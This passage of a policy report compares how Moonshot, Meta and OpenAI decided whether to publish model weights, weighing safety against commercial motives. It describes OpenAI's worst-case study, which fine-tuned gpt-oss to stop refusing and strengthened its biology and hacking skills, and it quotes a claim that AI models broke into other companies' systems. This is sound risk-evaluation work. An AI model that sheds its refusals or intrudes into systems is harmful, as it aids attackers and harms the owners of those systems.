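Fine-tuning a published model can also produce something valuable. Tunguz (2026), in *Cursor, Kimi & the Open Source Imperative*, reports that the American company Cursor, which he values at $50 billion, built its flagship model on weights from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. But fine-tuning starts from what the old model can do, so somebody has to pay for large new training runs to keep pace with the frontier. Running the model is expensive too. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* points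 out that downloading weights saves the cost of research, but every answer still uses computing power that someone must buy.

The threat of a fork therefore restrains a model developer much less than it restrains a software company. If the developer closes its next model, people will keep adapting the last open one, but their versions will probably not match the new model. A more serious threat is that users switch to a competitor's open model, which requires a competitor with money for training. There are several at present. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) wrote in October that without two new American releases, more than 20 open-weight models from Chinese companies would have been better than the best Western one.

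The weakness of model forks mostly helps an agreement on dangerous models. If HashiCorp had closed Terraform because it was dangerous, the effort would have failed within 15 days, because the fork started with nearly all of Terraform's abilities. If a developer withholds a model with a new and dangerous ability, outsiders can start only from an earlier model that may lack it. An agreement would then need to bind only the few organisations that can afford to train a comparable model.

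However, the companies that paid for the software forks are among those few. Amazon and Google sell the computing power that open models run on, and they could finance a replacement for a withheld model if they wanted one badly enough. An agreement that included only the model's developer would leave them free to do so.

The software cases also suggest that some commercial developers would accept delay. HashiCorp chose to wait four years before making each release open. Foster and Germonprez describe a similar choice by Perforce, which owns the server-management tool Puppet. Puppet's public code is now several releases behind the version Perforce sells, and its users responded with a fork. A developer that earns money from hosted access during a mandatory delay might be comfortable with it. But a fixed date like HashiCorp's would be a bad fit for a dangerous model, because the model would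 become public on that date whether or not anyone had found a defence against it.

### Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3

Moonshot has already tightened its licence terms, much as the software companies did. According to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*, Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones. The licence for Kimi K2, released in July 2025, imposed few conditions. Willison (2026) describes it as requiring products above a certain size to display the model's name. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, it added a condition aimed at companies that sell access to the model.

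The licence included in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* requires some companies to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The requirement covers any company that runs a "Model as a Service" business, which lets others send their own inputs to a language model or fine-tune one, if the company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in total over any 12 months. All revenue counts, so a hosting company that earns $25 million a year must negotiate even if K3 would bring in only $1 million of that. A bank that runs K3 only for its own staff does not need this agreement, however large it is.

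Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because nearly every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. The licence doesn't specify a price. Exploring ChatGPT cites an August Reuters report that Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of revenue in some of these deals. The Chinese firm Chinasoft has disclosed a revenue-sharing arrangement, and the American cloud provider DigitalOcean has confirmed a commercial agreement. Alibaba was preparing similar terms for its next large model, and Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open also has a revenue threshold.

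Moonshot needs other companies to host K3 because it can't serve all its customers on its own machines. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling the model, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. MongoDB and Elastic, by contrast, had their own hosted versions to protect and wanted the cloud providers to pay or leave. Moonshot would lose much of its market if the companies hosting K3 left, which limits how much it can charge them.

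The K3 licence may be hard to enforce against anyone unwilling to pay. Lambert observes that almost no one complies with the rules on displaying a model's name, and that Meta's similar licence is unproven in court. Large hosting companies seem willing to sign contracts, though, and these can include terms that the public licence lacks. Databricks offers Kimi models to its business customers but forbids using them to build competing models, which the public K3 licence does not. Moonshot could use the same kind of contract to make hosts watch for misuse or cut off dangerous customers, if it had a reason to.

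Contracts also expose Moonshot to pressure from governments. Previously, an American company could download the weights and sell access without dealing with Moonshot. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who thinks it is unclear whether courts would let the US government forbid that, because the download might count as an exempt transfer of information. A revenue-sharing contract is clearly a transaction, and the government can block transactions with foreign companies that it considers a security risk. Officials who wanted Moonshot to withhold a dangerous model could therefore threaten to cut off some of its income, or offer to leave that income alone if it agreed. This pressure would work only before release, since blocking the contracts afterwards would not undo the release.

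## Meta: from Llama to closed models and back to partial release

Meta has changed its policy more often than Moonshot, which published its weights to win users and then tightened the terms. Meta published the weights of its main language models from 2023 to 2025, kept the next ones closed, and in August 2026 went back to publishing some of them. Mark Zuckerberg, who founded Meta and controls it, gave reasons for almost every change, so readers can compare his reasons with what the company did.

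| Date | Model | Weights | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama | For approved researchers | Non-commercial research only |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Public | Use policy; very large companies need permission |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Public | Much the same |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Public | Much the same |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed | |
| 5 August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed | |
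| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Public | Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed | |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Public | Use policy, revenue limit, product label |

### Llama and the letter of July 2024

Meta gave the first Llama only to researchers who applied for it, but within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. Llama 2 was free for commercial use, but its licence required any company whose products already had more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission, which Meta could refuse. Very few companies are that large, and most of them compete with Meta. So Meta's policy included a commercial restriction even when it was most open.

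Llama brought Meta more influence than income. Fortune (2026) reports that outside developers downloaded and adapted the models, while rivals earned more by selling access to theirs.

On 23 July 2024 Meta published Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. Zuckerberg defended the release in a letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Fortune (2025) quotes his claim that open source is "necessary for a positive AI future" because it gives more people the benefits of AI and keeps power out of a few companies' hands. He also made a business case, arguing that releasing Llama cost Meta no revenue because it did not sell access to models. He complained that Apple's rules had long limited what Meta could build for iPhones, and he did not want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. This is a defensive form of commoditizing a complement, in which models are the complement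 and Meta's apps are the product.

Zuckerberg's argument about revenue holds only while Meta does not sell access to its models. Once it does, releasing them is no longer harmless to the company. He had in effect described, two years in advance, the circumstances in which a company like his would publish less.

He had also said on a 2024 podcast, according to Fortune, that a significant change in what AI could do might make it unsafe to open-source. Meta made this a written policy in its *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025. If a model would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack, Meta would not release it until it had reduced the risk. If a model would make possible an attack nobody could otherwise carry out, Meta would stop developing it. This is a threshold position, and it counts in Meta's favour that it announced the policy more than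 a year before launching a closed flagship model.

### From "careful" to closed

Llama 4 came out in April 2025 and disappointed people. Meta had submitted one version to a popular ranking in which users vote on chatbots' answers, and published a different one. It had also previewed a much larger model, Behemoth, and then held it back. Zuckerberg rebuilt the company's AI work around a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and hired Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, to lead it. The deal also gave Meta about half of Scale for some $14 billion.

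In the letter of 30 July 2025 that opened this report, Zuckerberg wrote that the benefits of superintelligence (AI that surpasses people) should reach the world as broadly as possible, but that it would raise new safety concerns, so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Asked about the change on an earnings call the same day, he replied that his thinking had not particularly changed. Meta had always published some models and kept others, he said, and he expected it to go on sharing leading ones. He repeated the concern about safety. He also said, as he had not in the letter, that some models were becoming too big for most people to run, and he wondered whether publishing those would mainly help competitors.

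On 8 April 2026 Meta's new lab launched Muse Spark as a closed model, and Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include open ones. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) calls this a clean break from Llama, which had received a "middling reaction" from users and in independent rankings.

Muse Spark was good, though not the best. *Life After Llama* reports that it scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests of economically useful work. OpenAI's and Google's best models scored 57, and Anthropic's scored 53. Meta acknowledged that its model was weaker at coding and at working through long tasks on its own.

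On 9 July 2026 Meta started selling access to an updated version, Muse Spark 1.1, through an API, so the revenue argument of 2024 no longer applied to Meta. According to Quartz (2026), the company had never before charged businesses to use one of its AI models. It charged $1.25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $4.25 per million output tokens, which Zuckerberg put at roughly a quarter of what Anthropic and OpenAI charged for comparable models.

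### The promise to resume

Zuckerberg set out his new position on 10 August 2026 in an essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued mainly that safety will come from a balance of power, with advanced AI in as many hands as possible. He called open source a positive force, said it would be a mistake to restrict it, and promised that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon" now that its new lab was up and running.

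He conceded that there had been a pause by using the word "resume", and he explained it by saying the lab had been busy getting started, without citing danger or money. That may be part of the reason, since preparing a model for publication takes work, but it can't be all of it, because the same lab launched one closed model in April and sold another in July.

Meta released Muse Glimmer on the same day. It has 30 billion parameters, and Meta made it by distillation, training it on the outputs of the larger Muse Spark. The model card, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026), describes a model for carrying out tasks on consumer hardware. Its Apache 2.0 licence does not forbid particular uses or limit the size of the user. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) called the licence a step up from the "janky" Llama licences.

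Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a far larger model. Meta had launched that model with closed weights only five days earlier (Patience, 2026, *Meta Reopens Its Models*).

Zuckerberg's essay does not commit Meta to publishing its best work, though readers could easily think it does. He wrote that the "most dangerous scenario" would be leading labs that train powerful models and keep them for themselves, however much they rationalise this as responsible. His worry there was a lab using a model internally that nobody outside could match, which does not describe a company selling subscriptions to a closed model. Most of the essay is about giving everyone access through a personal agent that runs on Meta's computers, with a free basic version and a private mode in which Meta cannot see what users do. Open weights are an addition to this plan, which would work without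 them. Stallman would still object to such an agent, because a private mode deals only with the spying.

In the essay, Zuckerberg also wrote that nobody, himself included, should be the sole decision-maker on superintelligence, and that Meta was giving its independent board of directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. The board may not be much of a check. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta is founder-controlled, and his shares carry most of the votes, so directors who refused him too often could lose their seats. He also wrote that the board would approve the criteria but only review the releases, which may mean it cannot stop one. Still, overruling his own directors on safety would be embarrassing and might be expensive in court, so the arrangement is a stronger commitment than a blog post alone.

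### Two models in four days

Meta released two closed models, Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October 2026. *Meta Introduces Muse Wonder AI Model To Enable Advanced Agent Tasks* (Faridi, 2026) connects the launch to Meta's efforts to earn subscription income outside advertising. Lambert places the new models behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on ordinary benchmarks, and level with the best from OpenAI and Google.

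Three days later Meta kept its August promise by releasing Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them for any one token, which makes it faster than its size suggests. It can run at home on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, each with 512 gigabytes of memory. Meta's announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), lists seven companies that sell access to the model from the first day.

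Lambert puts the released model somewhat above GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It was behind Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, both of which had been out for about two months or longer. It was probably also more than one version behind Meta's own recent work, since Lambert thinks it is Muse Spark 1.2 with additional safety training, and Meta had already moved on to Muse Spark 1.3 and then to Wonder. The release therefore roughly halved the gap between the best American and the best Chinese open models, but people could already get everything it offered, in a somewhat better form, from China.

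The licence is Meta's own and is much more restrictive than Glimmer's. Meta's announcement mentions "limited commercial terms" under which many developers can use the model for free. Lambert lists the conditions:

- Products built on the model must display the words "Built with Muse".
- Companies that deploy it and take in more than $20 million a month, counting their whole business, need a separate licence from Meta.
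- Every user must accept a policy on acceptable uses.
- The same terms reach modified versions of the model and also its outputs.

Meta's licence allows internal research and applications. Its revenue limit looks like the one in Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, but Meta's $20 million is for one month and Moonshot's is for twelve, so Meta's limit is in effect twelve times as high. Lambert thinks both companies want a share of the money when a large host resells their models.

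The condition on outputs is hard to reconcile with the August essay, in which Zuckerberg defended distillation and asked American policymakers to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Meta's terms may apply to a new model that another developer trains on text generated by Muse Spark Open, though Lambert considers the legal position unclear. The terms restrict learning from Meta's model without forbidding it, but Meta evidently wants more freedom to learn from others than it grants them.

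### The safety explanation

If Meta chose which models to publish based only on how dangerous they are, it would hold back its most capable models and publish those that pass a test it set beforehand. It would also publish harmless models that it could have sold, because the lost revenue would not affect its decision.

Several facts fit this explanation. Meta had a written threshold before it closed any of its models. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Wang gave security as one reason for keeping Wonder, Meta's most capable model, closed. Meta gave the open model extra safety training to make it harder to misuse without the filters that a company can put around a hosted model. Lambert estimates that this lowered its score on the Artificial Analysis index by about one point, a small but real sacrifice. Meta also tested the model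 under what it now calls the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, which covers the most severe risks, and announced that the model had met the thresholds for release. Since better Chinese models were already public, releasing this one probably added little risk.

Earlier in the year, Meta kept Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1 closed, though it sold the second. Both were presumably weaker than Muse Spark 1.2, so if that model was safe enough to publish in October, they should have been too. They are close to the test case from the start of this report, a valuable model that its developer withheld for some reason other than danger.

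Safety concerns may have justified Meta's pause, but Zuckerberg did not give them as the reason. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 did not exist in April, so a model that adds little risk in October, when better ones are freely available, might have added more in the spring. It might also have needed extra safety training that Meta had not yet done. If this was the reason, Zuckerberg had a strong motive to say so, because it would have made the pause look responsible rather than just a result of Meta being busy.

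The timing in August also suggests that danger was not the obstacle. Five days after launching Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model, Meta promised to publish it, and the model cannot have become safer in that time. The promise does show that Meta expected the model to pass its final test. Meta made the promise publicly about nine weeks before the open version was ready, which is awkward if the test is supposed to be able to stop the release.

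The test itself is difficult to judge from outside. When Meta released the weights, it had published detailed results in a model card and promised that the full evaluation report would follow soon. That order is tolerable for a closed model, which the company can still withdraw if a reader of the report finds a mistake, but with open weights the report comes too late to affect the release. Meta also describes strong safeguards in its announcement but doesn't report how well they hold up after someone fine-tunes the model to remove them, which is the more important result for a downloadable model.

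A passage in the August essay makes the threshold look even looser. On biological and chemical weapons, Zuckerberg called for humility, noted that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, and wrote that if harmful examples begin to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". He also said that labs should keep reducing these risks in their models. But waiting for examples suits only a product that can be recalled, and an open model can't be, because everyone who wants the file will have it by the time the model has supplied the first example.

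### The business explanation

If Meta decides what to release on commercial grounds, we would expect it to keep closed what it can sell and publish what it cannot sell for much or what helps it sell something else. We would also expect its licence to restrict companies that might profit from the model at Meta's expense, and its policy to change when its income changes.

The sequence fits a commercial explanation rather well. Meta published its best models while it sold no access to them, closed the next one a few months before it began selling access, and reserved its strongest for a product it wants people to subscribe to. Zuckerberg had told investors that publishing very large models might mainly help competitors. The licence's revenue limit of $20 million a month has no bearing on safety, because an attacker is unlikely to be a company that large. By October, Meta could no longer charge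 much for Muse Spark Open because better models were free.

Meta's benefit from publishing it is less certain. Patience sees the August releases as a way to get Meta's models onto hardware that Meta does not control, such as other companies' PCs. Lambert has found that Western open models get far more use than Chinese ones of the same size and quality, even when the Chinese ones come first, so demand for a Western open model already existed. Publishing may also help Meta in Washington. Zuckerberg presented American open models as a matter of national leadership in an essay that asked the government for several favours, and a company that publishes the strongest American open model is in a better position to ask for them.

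Two things count against the business explanation, or at least against simple versions of it. Muse Spark Open competes with Meta's own API, and if Lambert is right about where it came from, Meta gave seven hosting companies a model almost as good as one it had launched commercially ten weeks earlier. The licence lets Meta claim something back from the largest of them, and hosting customers may not have been worth much to a company that relies on advertising. But a company that cared only about revenue from its models would probably have waited longer.

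The other problem with the business explanation is that it can account for opposite decisions. Llama 4's poor reception could be a reason to close, since openness had not won enough developers to justify the expense. It could equally be a reason to stay open, because a company that is behind has little to sell and needs users. Both arguments are plausible, so someone who knew only that Llama 4 had flopped could not have used them to predict what Meta would do next. Zuckerberg gave the best version of the explanation in 2024, when he argued that openness costs little for a company that doesn't sell access. This implied in advance that Meta would have less reason to publish if it began selling access, and Meta then started to sell access and published less.

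For the same reason, the Llama years are weaker evidence of principle than they look. Giving away a model that was expensive to train was generous, but by Zuckerberg's own account it cost Meta no revenue, so it did not show what he would do when releasing a model would reduce revenue.

On balance, business reasons better explain which models Meta published and when, though safety had some influence on the form in which it published them. Meta may be sincere about its danger threshold, but there is no public case yet in which the threshold stopped it from publishing a model it had a commercial reason to publish. Under this report's definitions, Meta's openness is therefore mainly a commercial commitment with an untested danger threshold attached.

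### Critics of the company and critics of the argument

In *Why I don't trust Mark Zuckerberg and his "AI future for everyone"*, the writer Josh Bernoff argues that a leader such as OpenAI wants to restrict access to people who pay, while a "laggard" such as Meta wants to "empower everyone" to improve its position. Someone can agree with Zuckerberg that advanced AI should be in many hands and still doubt, because of this motive, that Meta will put it there. But the argument doesn't fully predict Meta's behavior, because Meta was also behind in April 2026 and chose to keep its weights closed.

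PPC Land, which covers the advertising trade, counted the words in the August essay. In 6,542 words, "open source" appears 16 times and "balance of power" 23 times, but advertising, the business that pays for Meta's AI work, is never mentioned. The omission does not prove anything, but Zuckerberg was franker in 2024, when he gave the business reason alongside the principle.

Lambert's criticism is more useful because he wants American open models to succeed. He welcomed Muse Spark Open but thinks a complicated, non-standard licence is an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win users back. He expects many people to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations.

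Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, rejects the argument itself. He told Fortune (2026) that governments should help bring about a pause in advanced AI development. AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently broken into other companies' systems, and he asked what made Meta think anybody could control something far more capable. It makes little difference to Aguirre whether Meta is sincere, and a sincere Meta might be worse because it would publish more.

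Meta's defenders can reply that a careful developer would release a weaker model and keep the strongest. Critics cannot reasonably complain both that Meta publishes dangerous technology and that it withholds its best models. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an 816B-Parameter Open-Weight Model With 1M-Token Context* (2026) summarises Wang's position similarly. In that summary, Meta generally does not open its most capable models, partly for safety, but plans to keep releasing powerful ones.

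The reply is a fair account of what happened in October. Wonder is much stronger than Muse Spark Open, and nobody outside Meta can show that it would be safe to publish. But a developer interested only in profit would have done the same thing that week, so the choice doesn't show whether Meta acts on principle or for profit. Kitson reports that Wang also cited performance, which is a commercial reason because customers pay for it.

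Another problem with the reply is that "never publish the best model" restricts a model because of its rank, which does not determine how dangerous it is. Once Meta replaces Wonder with a better model, the rule will permit publishing Wonder however dangerous it is. A careful developer needs a limit that stays the same as models improve. Meta's framework is meant to provide one, so it matters a great deal whether the framework ever prevents a release that Meta wants to make.

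### What Meta might accept

Meta already withholds the weights of its strongest model and earns money from doing so. An agreement that asked only for this would therefore change little for Meta, and the other parties would gain little by offering something in exchange. They could usefully seek a fixed limit instead of one that moves whenever Meta builds a stronger model, so that a model above a stated level of danger stays closed even after Meta has a better one to sell.

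Meta would be harder to persuade to delay releases. In the August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable" and that any policy slowing American releases by a month could add significant risk to American leadership. But he allowed that where American labs are more than a few months ahead, taking more time over new risks may lead to safer solutions. He objects to delaying while competitors continue, so matching restraint by the Chinese developers would remove much of his objection. Without that restraint, the objection is strongest for open models, because Meta is trying to catch up with Chinese ones.

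He also argued that American developers face more restrictions on training data than foreign ones, and asked the US government to ease these restrictions and keep distillation permissible. Officials could offer such changes in return for a binding limit on release. But easier access to data and to other companies' outputs would help Meta build stronger open models and so reach the limit sooner.

Two of his proposals could help an agreement work. Under the first, leading labs would share unfinished versions of new models with the government during training, which would warn officials early that a model is approaching the limit. He intends this as a substitute for delay, but a government could also use it to decide when delay is necessary. The second is an industry-wide version of Meta's board process, in which someone other than the chief executive approves the criteria for release. If several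 companies adopted the same criteria, they would have most of a coordination agreement. They would still need a way to stop a founder with a majority of the votes from changing his mind, as Zuckerberg has done at least twice.

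## OpenAI: GPT-2, the closed years and gpt-oss

OpenAI changed its policy in roughly the opposite order to Meta. In 2019 it withheld GPT-2 because the model might be dangerous, then published it nine months later. It kept every new language model after that closed until it released gpt-oss in August 2025. By then, Chinese companies were giving away strong models. OpenAI's executives explained most of these decisions in public, and one executive was unusually frank about which reason came first.

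### GPT-2 and an early attempt to coordinate

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write several coherent paragraphs, though it often needed a few tries. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company would withhold the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam and abuse. OpenAI instead published a version about a twelfth of the size.

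OpenAI's announcement, co-written by Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, called this decision an experiment and said OpenAI was not sure it was right. OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped that few would do so at first, and that the field would use the time to discuss when to publish.

OpenAI then released larger versions in steps. MIT Technology Review describes this "staged release" as a revised position that OpenAI adopted in May. The dates and sizes below are from OpenAI's report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019).

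| 2019 | Largest version published | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | People might misuse the full model |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model like this one |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had published a model of the full size |
| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse, and others had released larger models |

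Meanwhile, four research institutions studied the versions that OpenAI had not yet published. A team at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's texts, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest. OpenAI treated this small difference as a reason to publish the full model. This was an early use of marginal risk, measured against a model that OpenAI had released three months before.

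The episode was also an informal attempt at coordination between developers. In August, OpenAI called coordination "difficult, but possible". Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had decided not to release its large version of GPT-2, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had held back the larger versions of a similar model. Solaiman and colleagues also mention Connor Leahy in Munich, who had planned to publish his own copy of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. But a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done.

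The restraint on models of this size therefore lasted between six and nine months. It depended on persuasion and example, and a few people who disagreed were enough to end it. OpenAI also found the conversations awkward, because they meant talking candidly about proprietary systems and it was often unclear whom to contact in another organisation. A formal agreement would at least settle whom to contact.

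OpenAI released its first product in June 2020, so withholding GPT-2 in 2019 protected no sales. This makes the episode the best evidence that OpenAI's concern about danger was sincere. But the decision also brought publicity, and Solaiman and colleagues believed that media attention had caused much of the online discussion about misusing the model.

### How competition became the main reason

OpenAI's first product was an API that gave customers access to GPT-3, a much more capable model than GPT-2. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the weights. Sales would help pay for its research. Few organisations could have run such large models anyway. And OpenAI could cut off customers who misused a hosted model, but could not adjust access to a published one.

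When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also kept secret how it had built the model, including its size and training data. The technical report, as quoted on downes.ca, cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said the secrecy was mainly due to competition, and that safety would become an important reason later, as models grew more capable (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe'*).

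In another interview that month, which the blogger Boucher quotes, Sutskever said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong." He expected AI to become so powerful that publishing it would make no sense. In emails from 2016, OpenAI's founders had already discussed becoming less open later, while valuing openness for recruitment.

In Stanford eCorner's recording *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), an interviewer asks Sutskever whether OpenAI closed its models for safety or for money. He replies that AI is in a "competitive phase" and that capabilities are not yet high enough for safety to be the main reason, but that safety will one day be the obvious reason not to publish. His safety case for closure therefore depends on a capability threshold that, by his own account, OpenAI had not reached when it closed its models.

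OpenAI's submission to the US government a year later supports the same conclusion. OpenAI (2024) wrote that even its most capable models were "not rated as especially risky", yet it had still not released the weights of GPT-3, which was nearly four years old. As with Meta's first Muse models, danger was probably not the main reason.

OpenAI defended itself by arguing that hosting had a safety benefit even for models below its danger threshold. With Microsoft, it had found state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and disrupted their work, which it could not have done if they had run the models on their own machines. This is a good argument for hosting a company's best models but a poor one for hosting GPT-3, since a hacker in 2024 could download Llama 2 instead.

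OpenAI did not publish its language models during these years, but it published some others, including Whisper, which transcribes speech, and CLIP, which matches images with text.

### "On the wrong side of history"

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that could reason through hard problems at a much lower cost than its American competitors. Soon afterwards a Reddit user asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about releasing weights. Altman replied that OpenAI was discussing it, and that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI shared his view and that the matter was not its highest priority. Willison reproduces the whole answer.

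The phrase "wrong side of history" became famous without these qualifications, but they are better evidence of how firm the commitment was. Altman was giving a personal opinion that some of his colleagues rejected. The phrase is also ambiguous, because someone can be on the wrong side of history by being unjust or merely by backing the losing technology.

In February Altman asked his followers on X which kind of model OpenAI should open, and 53.9% chose one at the level of o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI was then selling. On 31 March he announced that an open model would arrive within months. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, attributed the decision to customers. Some wanted to fine-tune a model for a special task, and others needed to run one on their own premises or keep full control of their data.

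*Why OpenAI caved to open-source* (Goldman, 2025) reports two commercial explanations from people in the industry for OpenAI's plan to release an open model. Naveen Rao of Databricks doubted that the plan was mainly a reaction to DeepSeek. He thought OpenAI wanted to reach places its hosted models could not, such as a bank that keeps customer data in-house or a factory machine with no internet connection. Rowan Curran, an analyst at Forrester, said an open model would let OpenAI offer a large customer a complete system that runs partly in the cloud and partly on the customer's own hardware.

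OpenAI had argued against open release, saying Chinese companies would use its technology to improve their own models. Now one of its executives argued that open models would help American AI prevail over Chinese AI, and that closed models protected America's advantage. Rao said the company was "talking out of both sides".

In July, OpenAI postponed the model's release to run further safety tests and review high-risk areas, according to the technology newspaper Digitimes. Chinese developers were releasing models every month, so the delay probably put OpenAI at some disadvantage.

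### What OpenAI released

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published two text-only models (*Introducing gpt-oss*, 2025). The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token, and runs on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller, gpt-oss-20b, has 21 billion parameters and runs on a device with 16 gigabytes, such as a good laptop. Both carry the Apache 2.0 licence, and OpenAI added a usage policy. Apache 2.0 lets companies of any size use the models, whereas the licences for Llama and Kimi K3 require some large companies to get permission first.

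By OpenAI's measurements, the larger gpt-oss model came close to o4-mini on the main reasoning tests and beat it on competition mathematics and health questions, while the smaller one was about as good as o3-mini. OpenAI was selling access to both o4-mini and o3-mini, so Goldman's claim in April that it could not release an open model that competed with its paid ones proved at least partly wrong.

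The sacrifice was limited, however, because OpenAI had a stronger reasoning model, o3, and people expected GPT-5 within weeks. The release also gave away few secrets. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, whom Goldman cites, observed that OpenAI had built the models only from components that were already public. A wish to protect its secrets may explain why OpenAI trained new models for the release when it could have published o4-mini. Publishing o4-mini can't have been much more dangerous, since its abilities were so similar.

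OpenAI said the release would let smaller organisations and poorer countries use models that they could not otherwise afford, and let governments keep sensitive data at home. In *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), it also made the political argument that countries choosing between American and Chinese technology would have an incentive to build on "democratic AI". It cited a new White House plan that favoured open models.

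OpenAI's commercial reason for the release was that open models "complement our hosted models". In Spolsky's sense, they are complements for some customers and substitutes for others. A bank that may not send data outside could not have bought the API, so giving it a free model costs OpenAI nothing, and the bank may later pay for hosted models in less sensitive work. But a start-up that was paying for o4-mini can now run something similar elsewhere for less, and OpenAI loses a sale if it does. The release makes business sense if there are many customers like the bank, or if the start-up would have left for a Chinese model anyway.

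### Training the model to be dangerous

Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused harmful requests. That figure is of little use for judging the risk of open weights, because fine-tuning can remove the refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers instead played the part of a well-funded attacker and tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could.

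OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one further. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. This training did not damage its other abilities. Then they used the company's best internal methods to train separate versions to be good at biology and at breaking into computer systems.

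The researchers compared the results with two standards. One was OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy that grades models by the severe harm they could help cause. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so the researchers used it as a reference point. The other was the best open models from rivals, namely DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

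The extra training raised the model's biology scores considerably, partly because the model had stopped refusing. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower than o3 on the other three. On further tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model. It was generally the most capable of the open models, but by small margins.

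The training hardly improved performance in cybersecurity. No version scored higher than o3, and none of the models, including o3, succeeded in simulated computer networks without hints. The model mostly failed for mundane reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a good approach too early.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss stayed below the High capability level and added little to what open models could already do. Three independent groups of experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many of their recommendations. The conclusion seems reasonable to me for a model of this strength, but the margin in biology was not large. OpenAI was already treating its ChatGPT Agent as High in that field.

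The researchers also noted that their training data were limited and their tools simple, so a real attacker might do better, and could also combine the model with specialised software. But they did not give the rival models the same harmful training, so they underestimated how dangerous those models could become. This makes gpt-oss look worse by comparison, which strengthens the finding that it added little.

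OpenAI roughly halved the amount of certain biology data in gpt-oss's training but did not do this for o4-mini, and the two models performed about equally well on biology. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to make open models safe by filtering their training data, though halving is a mild filter and a stricter one might work better.

### Why the verdict depends on rivals

Because OpenAI could not intervene after releasing gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than in earlier releases. Marginal risk depends on what other developers have already published.

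Suppose danger could be scored from 0 to 100, High begins at 60, and the best open model scores 40. A developer releases a model that scores 44 and correctly reports that it adds little danger. If four more developers each release a model that scores 4 points higher than the last, the fifth release reaches 60, even though all five developers correctly reported that their models added little. If the best open model had scored only 20 at the start, releasing the same first model would have looked reckless, because it would have added 24 points.

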